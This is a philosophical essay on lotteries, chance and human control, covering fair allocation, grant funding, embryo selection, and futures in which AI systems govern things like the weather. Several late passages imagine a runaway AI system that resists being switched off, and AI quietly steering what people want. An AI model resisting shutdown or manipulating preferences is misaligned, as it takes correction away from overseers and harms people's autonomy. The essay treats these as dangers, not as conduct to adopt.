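The British philosopher John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness is about claims, meaning goods we owe to particular people. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the only available kidney. Giving it directly to one overrides the other's claim, while a draw at least gives her a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He thinks she should still get a chance if her claim is slightly weaker, since it would be odd for that chance to drop from a half to nothing because she is 49% likely to survive and the other patient is 51% likely. He therefore suggests weighting the lottery by the strength of each claim.

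The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, adapt his example to two patients who need a kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving and one with a 1% chance. If the second patient won the kidney, the first would have a serious grievance. They answer that lotteries should include only people whose claims are fairly close in strength, which seems right.

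In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone values lotteries because they keep reasons out of a decision. A head teacher with one place left can't favour her friend's daughter if she pulls the name out of a hat. A lottery also excludes good reasons, so it is most useful after people have taken those into account, or when they would probably choose for bad reasons.

Jon Elster adds in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) that reasons sometimes can't settle a choice. Two candidates may be equally good as far as anyone can tell, or finding the better one may not be worth the effort. One of his main examples is a custody dispute between two fit parents. A court that takes a year to find out which is slightly better may hurt the child more than a wrong decision would, so Elster takes seriously the idea of tossing a coin. He thinks people resist this because they hate to admit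 they have no reason for a choice.

An AI system that could quickly and cheaply identify the better parent would give the court a reason to choose between them that it now lacks, and an impartial system could replace the head teacher's hat. But Broome's argument would hold even if AI could predict outcomes perfectly, because two patients can have equal claims to a kidney however much anyone knows about them.

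### Ten employers and one model

Lots can also spread mistakes more evenly, as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They claim that an employer who turns down a good applicant for a silly reason doesn't usually wrong her. If he interviews only people with purple shoelaces, he pursues his own aims badly, but he has no duty to her to pursue them well, and she can apply elsewhere. But if every firm screens applicants with the same program, they will all reject her for her shoelaces. Creel and Hellman think this wider exclusion does need justifying. Competition between suppliers may not prevent it, because rival programs often learn from the same data.

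Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, though the supplier may adapt its models to each company. Suppose ten employers share a model that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants.

| Arrangement | Good applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| All ten use one model | 20% |
| Ten models make independent errors | 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million |
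| One model, but each employer gives everyone it rejects a 10% chance by lot | 0.2 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 7% |
| One model, and the supplier draws once for all ten employers | 0.2 × 0.9, or 18% |

The last row shows that the draws have to be separate. Employers could easily overlook this if they bought the lottery from the same supplier as the model.

The lottery also lets in some bad applicants. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are good, and the model wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. If it passes 400 good applicants and 50 bad ones, 89% of those it passes are good. A 10% lottery among the applicants it rejected adds about 10 good ones and 45 bad ones, which lowers the share of good applicants to 81%. An employer might accept that for first interviews, but a hospital shouldn't appoint anaesthetists this way.

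Selection can include some chance with little loss of quality. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several equally accurate models and picking one at random for each decision. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, both will still get some interviews, and the employer loses little or nothing. Jain and colleagues suggest giving half the places to the strongest candidates and filling the rest by lottery from those near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, this lowered the expected quality of the people selected by about 2% but cut by more than 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

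They also tested the idea on Swiss records from 2003, using models to decide which unemployed people should get help. The lottery did only 0.8% worse than selection without one, partly because the predictions were poor. About 63% of the people ranked in the top quarter for risk stayed out of work for a year, compared with 44% of everyone. With a much better model, a lottery would do worse by comparison, but there would also be fewer mistakes to spread across people.

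Jain and colleagues wouldn't randomize criminal verdicts, since defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also don't think ordinary human inconsistency is a good substitute for a lottery, because prejudice tends to make the bad outcomes fall on the same groups.

### Research grants

Research funders have tried lotteries in several forms. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that review panels can't reliably rank the best proposals, so funders should use reviewers to identify the good ones and then choose among those by lottery. Applicants already depend heavily on luck. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers.

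According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to adopt such a lottery, in 2013. Many funders now sort proposals into three bands, fund the top band, reject the bottom and draw lots in the middle. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out that small differences in score near the edges of the bands then matter a lot. If two proposals are competing for one remaining grant, each has a one in two chance, but if a slightly higher score lifts another proposal into the band, their chances fall to one in three. Other funders draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that this can fund a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

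The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced a lottery in 2017 for its programme of risky projects. A jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and then the foundation put all the eligible ones into a real drum and drew the same number again, while its legal adviser supervised. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that women had submitted one in six of the funded proposals before the change and one in four afterwards. About 60% of both the jury's projects and the drawn ones led to publications, and the two groups did not differ in patent applications. These results are encouraging, but the programme was small, and counting publications wouldn't show whether the jury had picked more of the rare great successes.

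Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%. The share of applicants who were Asian or British Asian rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of award holders rose from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so the lottery may have helped mainly by persuading more of them to apply. More applications also mean more rejections. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications.

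Another British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), had less encouraging results. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) estimates that white applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than other applicants'. A more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so part of the improvement was luck. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals could have done little to close such gaps, because a lottery can't correct any bias in deciding who enters it.

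A German foundation for university teaching holds a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe a 2024 round that attracted 6,033 short outlines. The foundation drew 500 of them, invited full proposals from those applicants, and funded 152 after review. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this cost 68% less than asking everyone for a full proposal. Women received 47% of the awards, up from 38% in 2022. But in 2022 the foundation reviewed proposals on a first-come, first-served basis, which favoured people with time to spare, so some of the gain may come from dropping that rule. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred, though only 35% thought the lottery was fairer than ordinary review.

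Drawing lots wastes information when reviewers do know something. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected by a leading AI conference to see which rule for accepting a few more would have found those later cited most. Choosing the papers with the highest average review scores worked better than drawing at random. Some funders let a single enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal with a "golden ticket", but choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery. Funders' lotteries probably waste less information than this comparison suggests, because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the hopeless ones.

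### Assemblies and coin tosses

A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery, and they hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 members. In 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly's members were closer to public opinion than many politicians had expected.

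Such assemblies are less random than they sound, because most people decline to take part. Organizers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. Organizers usually draw from the volunteers under quotas for traits such as age, sex and region, which can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues present an algorithm they designed to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, which would be hard to do by hand.

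Individuals can also use chance when they can't make up their minds. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin on a website. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, over questions as serious as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. Many ignored the result, but it still influenced what people did overall. On important decisions, people assigned to make a change were happier six months later, on average, than those assigned to carry on as before. Because the assignment was random, the difference isn't just a sign that happier people make more changes. However, people rated their own happiness, many didn't answer the later surveys, and those who consult a website about leaving a partner may already be close to leaving.

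Levitt's result supports making the change when undecided, rather than tossing a coin. If undecided people tend to do better when they make the change, they should all make it, whereas tossing a coin would assign half of them to stay put. The coin toss gave Levitt's volunteers a push and made his experiment possible, but the result gave people a reason to choose one side, and so less reason to toss a coin.

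### Can we choose to leave things to chance?

Kahane thinks that acting to preserve the unbidden is nearly self-defeating, because such acts are "*themselves* instances of mastery". For example, a government that orders dating apps to make some matches at random is controlling how much chance affects whom its citizens meet. In his view, we could fully respect the value of the unbidden only by being completely passive. He suspects that people who oppose enhancement want to keep a familiar kind of unpredictability because they are afraid of a future they can't control.

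Elster's *Sour Grapes* suggests a further difficulty. He describes states that are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. Anyone who tries hard to fall asleep will probably stay awake, and anyone who tries to be spontaneous will look rehearsed. If openness to the unbidden is such a state, a couple won't achieve it by scheduling a surprise for every Friday evening.

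Kahane's objection doesn't distinguish control over whether there is chance from control over what chance brings. A referee who tosses a coin before a football match decides that there will be a toss, but he doesn't decide who kicks off. Similarly, a couple who stop using contraception have decided to try for a child, but Sandel would say that they can still be open to whatever child they have. If choosing to take a chance spoiled our openness to the result, only parents of unplanned children could be open in this way. Kahane's objection works against someone who thinks all control is bad, but Sandel objects to wanting too much of it.

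Still, anyone who designs a lottery has some control over its results, because she decides what can be drawn. A clinic that discards embryos with low scores for height and then draws among the rest has already influenced how tall the child will be. NERC's panels likewise decided much of the outcome before the draw.

Elster's point is harder to answer, but it concerns states of mind. A school can aim directly at giving every applicant an equal chance and succeed by running the draw properly, but it can't make its pupils humble in the same way. If the head announces that the lottery is meant to teach humility, pupils may become proud of their school's humility instead. They are more likely to become humble if the lottery has some other purpose and they notice for themselves how easily they might have lost.

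### Parents who could choose but draw

Suppose Ana and Luis have five embryos, and a clinic offers to rank them by polygenic score. They decline to see the scores and ask the embryologist to choose one by rolling a die, rerolling any six. Ana and Luis aren't picking traits, so they avoid the wilfulness Kahane associates with picking traits at random. Their daughter's talents will be no more their doing than if they had conceived her without IVF, and she won't have been chosen for outscoring the other embryos, which should ease Gheaus's worry about conditional love.

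Rolling a die doesn't put Ana and Luis in the same position as a couple who never had the option of choosing an embryo. Nobody chose this particular embryo, but they did choose to roll the die, so the grandparents can still ask them why. They have a decent answer if choosing by the scores would have gained them only two or three IQ points, but not if one of the embryos carries a fatal childhood disease, because that is a very good reason to choose another. Many funders screen applications before drawing lots, and Ana and Luis could sensibly ask the clinic to do the same, ruling out embryos with serious diseases before it draws among the rest.

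They also have to accept the result. A couple who ask for another roll because the first embryo is male are choosing their child's sex. Ana and Luis probably had much of the attitude Sandel recommends before they went to the clinic, and rolling a die is a way of acting on it. Rolling a die seems much less likely to change a controlling couple, who would still have eighteen years to organize their daughter's life.

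### A draw that a program could predict or override

People have spoiled lotteries by accident and on purpose. In December 1969, American officials drew capsules containing birthdays from a glass jar to decide the order in which they would draft young men for the Vietnam War. They had mixed the capsules badly, so men born late in the year tended to be called up sooner. Most computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, so anyone who knows both can work out the result. Eddie Tipton, who ran computer security for an association of American state lotteries, secretly added code that let him predict the winning numbers on a few days of the year. He pleaded guilty in 2017.

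Suppose an AI system can predict a draw for the last place at a popular school. If nobody can act on the prediction, the result is still outside everyone's control, and the families lose only some suspense by knowing it early. But if the official who numbers the applicants can see the prediction, he can choose who gets the place by giving the winning number to his friend's daughter, and the draw will still look fair.

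An override can do the same thing more gradually. Suppose ten children are in the draw, and the system can't predict the winner but can reject the result and order another draw. If it accepts only the two children with the highest predicted benefit, each of them has a one-in-two chance and the other eight have none. The override has then nearly replaced the draw, even though every draw was random. If the system rejects only one child, because she would be in danger at that school, the other nine each have a one-in-nine chance, and the draw stays largely intact.

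Even if the system never used its override, a mother whose son lost could complain that it could have ordered another draw, so his loss would no longer be simply bad luck. Gerald Dworkin's point about options applies here too.

Institutions can give up the power to interfere with a draw. The school could publish a numbered list of applicants, then use a fixed rule to pick the winner from next Saturday's national lottery numbers. Anybody could check the result, and nobody could have arranged the list to suit it. The Volkswagen Foundation's drum and legal adviser served the same purpose. But the school would have to accept bad results, and a good AI system would make that harder, because it could show after every draw how much better another child would have done. A society that wanted to leave some things to chance would have to keep refusing such advice, possibly for a very long time.

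### What designed chance can deliver

Fairness is the easiest of these goods for a lottery to provide. An honest draw gives people with equal claims equal chances, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Lotteries can also stop one model's mistakes from excluding the same people everywhere. But they can't make up for an unfair list of entrants, and many of the German applicants evidently didn't find the lottery fair, even when it saved them weeks of work.

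Diversity is less certain, because a lottery can only select from the proposals submitted. The British Academy's lottery seems to have attracted a wider range of applicants. But if they all asked the same chatbot for ideas, the winning projects would mostly be similar.

Sandel thinks lotteries can encourage humility. In *The Tyranny of Merit*, he proposes that elite universities reject applicants who couldn't cope with the work and draw lots among the rest. The winners would then find it harder to believe that they had got in entirely on merit. A 2020 experiment by Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Overconfident people behaved with less hubris as leaders when they had been chosen by lot from the best performers than when they had won the position outright. A lottery may also be easier on those who miss out. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded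 by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports the British Academy chief executive's view that rejected applicants now accept the outcome more readily.

But people can forget how the winners were chosen. Knoke reports that a researcher from the University of Bayreuth told a Volkswagen Foundation conference he had never heard anyone there say a colleague had merely been lucky in the draw. This suggests that people soon see a grant awarded by lottery as an achievement like any other. Students admitted through Sandel's lottery might likewise put the university's name on their CVs without mentioning the draw.

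An open lottery also gives people a reason to share, because luck is harder to overlook in a draw than in the natural lottery. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden's participants accepted less inequality when they knew it came from luck. But winning a draw doesn't oblige the winner to share. Lotteries probably do more for solidarity when everybody faces the same risk and nobody can buy a way out. The Vietnam draft lottery was meant to spread the danger more evenly, but for its first two years students, who came disproportionately from better-off families, could still defer their service.

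## Humility and gratitude in a future optimized by AI

Lotteries could keep a little chance in an optimized future, but AI systems would still determine most of what happened. Sandel's argument from humility is about how designing affects the designers, so it isn't obvious whom it applies to once machines do the designing.

Suppose AI systems can control the weather over a mountain valley. In a directed future, the residents vote every Sunday on the coming week's rain and sunshine, and the system carries out their decision. In a delegated future, the residents' grandparents gave the system the general aim of helping the valley flourish, and the residents now accept the weather it chooses. In a runaway future, the system pursues an aim that nobody endorses any longer, such as the largest possible wheat harvest, even though the residents switched from growing wheat to raising goats years ago.

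### Who wants mastery

In the directed valley, the voters who choose the weather have the drive to mastery, so Sandel's argument applies to them much as it does to parents at a clinic. But when the majority chooses a sunny week, it is still unbidden for a farmer who voted for rain. He used to put up with dry weeks because nobody caused them. Now he knows that his neighbours wanted to hold a barbecue, which is more likely to make him resentful than humble.

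The founders of the delegated valley set out to improve all its future weather. Their grandchildren chose none of this, so the rain is unbidden for them, though only relatively, because the founders set the aim behind it. One act of mastery could therefore lead to centuries in which people receive their weather without trying to control it. Sandel's argument counts heavily against the founders but hardly at all against their descendants.

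The founders might reply that they handed over control of the weather because they distrusted their own judgement. That is a kind of humility, but it isn't openness to the unbidden. A woman who hires the best interior designer may be modest about her own taste and still want a perfect house. The grandchildren may not be humble, since people who have always had good weather would probably complain the first time it was bad.

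In the runaway valley, no resident has any mastery. A system that maximizes wheat has a reason to control whatever affects wheat, including people who want to switch it off. But Sandel worries about a disposition that erodes the humility and sympathy of whoever has it, and nobody knows whether a program has either to lose. The residents have more of the unbidden than they could want, and it does them no good. So in the worst of these futures, the argument from humility applies only to whoever started the system. Sandel didn't write it to address AI, but anyone who wants to extend it to AI needs another argument to explain what is wrong in the runaway valley.

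### Holding the steering wheel

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these questions in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He uses the Chinese terms yang, for activity and control, and yin, for receptivity and letting go. They are close to what Sandel calls molding and beholding.

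In "Deep Atheism and AI Risk", Carlsmith describes an outlook he finds in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Like an ordinary atheist, a deep atheist thinks that no loving God made the world, but he also refuses to trust nature, or intelligence by itself, to produce anything good. Yudkowsky writes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." He thinks a future that human values haven't shaped is about as likely to be worth having as a shaken box of sand is to form a sandcastle.

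People who fear a runaway future may therefore want to hand control of it to the right sort of machine. *On green* shows where this can lead by retelling Yudkowsky's story "The Sword of the Good". A wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark means to replace the balance of the world, including its luck and misfortune, with a single will. But the Lord of Dark tells the hero that wizards talk about balance only when they don't want to bother helping people who are starving. The hero kills the wizard, checks the Lord of Dark's intentions with a magic sword, and lets him cast his spell.

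Carlsmith sympathizes with the complaint about the wizards but points out that the hero has given unlimited power to someone nobody can hold to account. This looks like Sandel's fear on the largest possible scale. Yet the Lord of Dark promises not to trust himself, so he doesn't seem to lack humility. If he is wrong, though, nobody can stop him, which suggests that humility matters much less in someone with that much power than in a parent.

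Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's mistrust. In the personal essay *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, lukstafi disputes that mistrust's assumptions about how intelligence, value and reality are related, but accepts that the risk from AI would remain. That seems right, because someone can think well of the universe and still want to know what a particular machine is trying to do.

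### Letting the rain fall

In "On green", Carlsmith asks whether any reason for restraint would remain if we had more knowledge and power. He uses "green", one of the colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering, to mean an attitude of respect toward nature, tradition and things as they are. One of his examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

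Two familiar reasons to leave things alone, as Ogion does, are that we may know too little to interfere safely, which was Hayek's point about planners, and that we may be too weak to change them, so trying would waste effort. AI would weaken both reasons. Carlsmith thinks another would remain, because people take joy in what they don't fully control. We love people who can surprise us and look back at us, and he asks what love would become if you could design your lover. Similarly, a surfer would enjoy a wave much less if she could control it completely.

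Carlsmith also retells an old story about God, who once had complete control of a perfect world but was alone in it. God therefore created free beings who might love him or turn against him, and they often turned against him. Carlsmith doubts that freedom works this way. Whoever makes a creature either gives it its values or lets some other process do so, and picking the values at random wouldn't make the creature any freer. He says the same is true when people make AI systems. But the story does explain why someone who could have complete control might not want it.

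This improves on Sandel's argument, in which openness to the unbidden is valuable mainly for the humility and sympathy it teaches. If Carlsmith is right, encountering something outside our control is also one of the pleasures that make life good, so even a perfectly humble person would feel its absence. But this shows only that we should want some things we don't control. It doesn't show whether the weather should be one of them, because the residents might get enough of this pleasure from their friends and goats.

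Carlsmith has doubts about green. He thinks it makes people too ready to accept death and too modest in their hopes, and he suspects that much of the value of a good future lies in radical change. He thinks a utopia could lose some joys and still be far better than the present. He likes the image of a garden, where somebody plants and weeds but also lets things grow. People who ran a valley this way might prevent floods and droughts but leave the rest of the weather alone.

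### The child whose wishes all come true

Kahane rejects most of Sandel's case but accepts that a person can get her own way too often. He draws on a long line of philosophers who hold that the real is whatever resists our will. A spoiled child immediately gets everything he asks for. The world still resists his will, as he will soon find out, but for now he has lost sight of this and can't easily tell facts from wishes. Kahane also wonders briefly whether the whole universe would be only a dream to God.

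In *The Uncontrollability of the World* (published in German in 2018 and in English in 2020), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues more broadly that modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that the world moves us less as they succeed. He begins with the example of snow, which we can't order and which melts when we pick it up. Rosa values what he calls resonance, in which something moves us, we respond to it, and the exchange changes us. This requires something we can reach but can't completely control. A conversation with a friend can have resonance, for example, because we don't write the friend's part.

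On Rosa's account, snow that the residents had voted for would be less exciting. It would still be good for skiing, but a child who knew that they had agreed on Sunday to have snow on Wednesday would have less reason to run to the window. In the valley that delegates its weather to the system, the child might still run, because Rosa's account requires only that her control be incomplete, and she has none. Her pleasure might fade, like that of the couple on the train, if she learned that the system had picked the day to delight her.

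Rosa is persuasive about particular experiences, but less so about the world as a whole, because controlling one thing can leave people freer to respond to another. Few people feel moved by hot water from a tap, though it would have astonished their great-great-grandparents. But they don't have to spend the morning carrying buckets, so they have more time for music or conversation.

The comparison to a spoiled child also fits poorly when people share what is being controlled. If four thousand residents vote on the weather, each has to live with everybody else's wishes, and hardly anyone gets exactly what she asked for. The danger is greater in private, where an AI system could give a person entertainment, praise and company that never conflict with what she wants. She could then lose touch with reality in Kahane's sense even if the weather remained unpredictable.

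### An extra $250

Yudkowsky doesn't want a superintelligence to arrange each person's life. In *Free to Optimize*, a 2009 essay, he worries about help so strong that our choices no longer affect what we get. Human helpers can't predict us well enough to do this completely, but he observes that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong.

His example is an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you the remaining $250. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money by your own efforts, but if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full million. Your work therefore makes no difference to your total unless you earn more than $1,000,000. By contrast, if an AI gave you a million dollars whatever you did, everything you earned would add to your total.

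| The AI's policy | Your total if you earn $999,750 | Your total if you earn nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second policy costs the AI far more but leaves the person it helps in charge of more of her life. Yudkowsky considers the objection that if she stopped working after the AI had handed over the $250 and left, she would have only $250. That is true, but the AI gave her so little only because it knew she would keep working. How much a helper controls therefore depends on what it would have done if she had acted differently, and she can't learn that from the amount she received.

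Yudkowsky takes his solution from the law. Judges follow precedent even where they could improve on it, because people can plan only if they know what the courts will do. A superintelligence could similarly offer "the gift of a world that works on improved rules", which people could understand and use for their own purposes. Nobody prays for gravity to make an exception for her aeroplane, he says, because people know that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines the superintelligence setting up these rules, fading into the background "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishing when people no longer need it.

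A reader of Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules people want would be too complicated to work like gravity. To enforce a rule against cruelty, for instance, a system would have to recognize cruelty, and such a system might amount to an alien mind in charge of everybody. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, but we can predict them because we think as they do. He admitted that a mind cleverer than ours would be harder to predict. The rules would also have to allow some bad outcomes. If the system makes an exception for every child about to fall off a cliff, it soon becomes the meddling god he wanted to avoid, unless a simple rule can keep children safe.

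Yudkowsky's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sandel's, since he fears that people will have too little mastery over their own lives. Yet both could accept a system that only limits how violent a storm can be. Nobody would then choose whether it rains on a particular wedding. The couple couldn't take credit for the sunshine or blame a neighbour for the rain, and they would still have reason to hire a tent.

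### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. Human effort is then no longer needed for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and people can redesign human nature as they like. A review quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* says that Bostrom imagines an AI that does exactly what we ask, so people direct this future. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this future with earlier utopias, where people still face illness and scarcity but handle them better.

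Chace explains that in a world optimized by AI, even gardening and exercise may seem pointless, and robots could be better parents than we are. Sandel called parenthood a school for humility. Parents could stop learning humility this way even if no one chose children's traits, because they would no longer need to raise their children. But looking after a child well is only part of what parents do, since a girl who wants her father to read to her wants him to do it even if a robot would read better.

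Some of Bostrom's own suggestions rely on the same idea. The Independent describes one he calls "sociocultural entanglement", which includes making a gift by hand for somebody you care about. Arena's *A Solved World* mentions another, the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you in particular to do something for her. A machine could knit a better scarf than your sister could, but it wouldn't be a scarf she had made. The gift of purpose is more delicate, because the need may not be real. If your friend really wants your company on a long walk, she has given you something to do that no machine can do for you. But if she invented the need because you looked bored, you may feel managed when you find out.

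Life in Bostrom's utopia might also make one kind of humility easier, since hardly anyone could claim to be self-made. But people can know they didn't earn what they have and still feel entitled to it, as heirs to large fortunes sometimes do.

### Can a machine give presents?

By Hauskeller's standards, a gift must be good for the person who receives it, and she must not have been able to demand it. In the directed valley, the majority demanded sunshine by voting for it, so it isn't a gift to them. The minority who lost the vote may not like it. In the runaway valley, a mild spring that suits the wheat may suit the goats too, but the system didn't intend to benefit anybody, so the goatherds are only lucky.

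In the delegated valley, the system follows a fixed policy and would give the same thing to anyone in the same position, but that doesn't prevent what it provides from being a gift. A grandmother who sends every grandchild a birthday cheque also has a policy, and the cheques are still gifts because her grandchildren can't demand them and she sends them out of fondness. The harder question is whether anyone behind the policy means the receiver well. If a company provides the weather for a monthly fee, the residents are its customers. If the founders paid for the system because they wanted their descendants to have an easier life, the good weather is a gift from them, much as a public park can be a gift from somebody who died a century ago. The program could be a giver only if it could care about the people it serves, and nobody knows how to establish that.

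Hauskeller also says that a gift is not a loan. The giver can't take it back. If the system, or whoever controls it, can stop the good weather at any time, the residents have something closer to a loan with no repayment date. They may have built houses on the old flood plain since the good weather began, in which case they now depend on it.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Pettit calls being subject to such a power domination. His example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald dotes on his wife and lets her do nearly everything she likes. She does these things only by his permission, because the law of the time would back him if he changed his mind. Kindness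 that a person can't refuse or check is therefore still domination.

The residents of the delegated valley are in a similar position if they can't correct the system or turn it off. Their gratitude may also become insincere, because people who depend on someone's goodwill have a reason to flatter him. Yudkowsky expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, and a system that controls the rain would resemble one fairly closely.

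Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, so a drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him. If the weather system isn't an agent, the domination comes from whoever can change its instructions, and in the runaway valley there may be no such person. But a system that resists being switched off behaves enough like an agent that the goatherds have much the same complaint.

This makes Pettit hard to combine with Sandel, because the usual remedy for domination is to give people control over whoever has power over them, and Sandel wants us to desire control less. But the residents can have the power to stop or correct the system without choosing each day's weather, just as voters can dismiss a government without drafting its laws. They can insist on this power and still accept whatever rain comes. It gives them very little protection, though, unless they understand enough to know when to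 use it and can cope afterwards, so the founders should have taken the flood plain into account.

### Cancer and other people

The strongest case against worrying about control begins with the harm the unbidden has already done to people. When Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that he was angry enough to want to remake a world where such things can happen. Carlsmith considers this some of Yudkowsky's most powerful writing. A friend's sudden cancer is as unbidden as musical talent, and it seems heartless to tell her that a world where it couldn't happen would lack something.

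Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom puts us in the position of the nature being preserved. He imagines an advanced civilization arriving on Earth and deciding that the most important thing is to preserve its natural splendour, starting with predators such as psychopaths. We wouldn't be grateful to these visitors for choosing not to intervene.

Sandel exempts healing, so he can agree that AI systems should cure cancer. But the exemption would cover a very large share of what a benevolent AI might do. It would presumably include preventing diseases, which could mean steering what people eat and how they live, and some people would count ageing as a disease too. Sandel's restraint would then apply mainly to traits that are already adequate and to matters such as whom people meet, where less is at stake. Defenders of this restraint would weaken their case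 if they regretted every cure as a loss of chance. They would do better to say that the chance events they value don't include the death of a nineteen-year-old.

Kahane adds that accepting what we can't change is quite different from refusing to change what we can. He also thinks the unbidden will not run out, partly because other people have wills of their own. Even if machines cured every disease and controlled the weather, a friend could still turn down your invitation, and your son could still become a monk. Parents could still learn openness from a child's developing will.

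This is a good answer to anyone who fears a world without surprises, but it assumes that AI systems don't shape what people want. Suppose the son became a monk because a system predicted that he would be happiest in a monastery and spent ten years making the idea attractive to him. His mother is still surprised, but his choice reflects the system's plan at least as much as his own will. If most people's choices came about this way, other people would no longer be an independent source of the unbidden. Someone who shares Kahane's confidence in other people's wills therefore has much more reason to stop AI systems from steering what people want than to stop them from controlling the weather.
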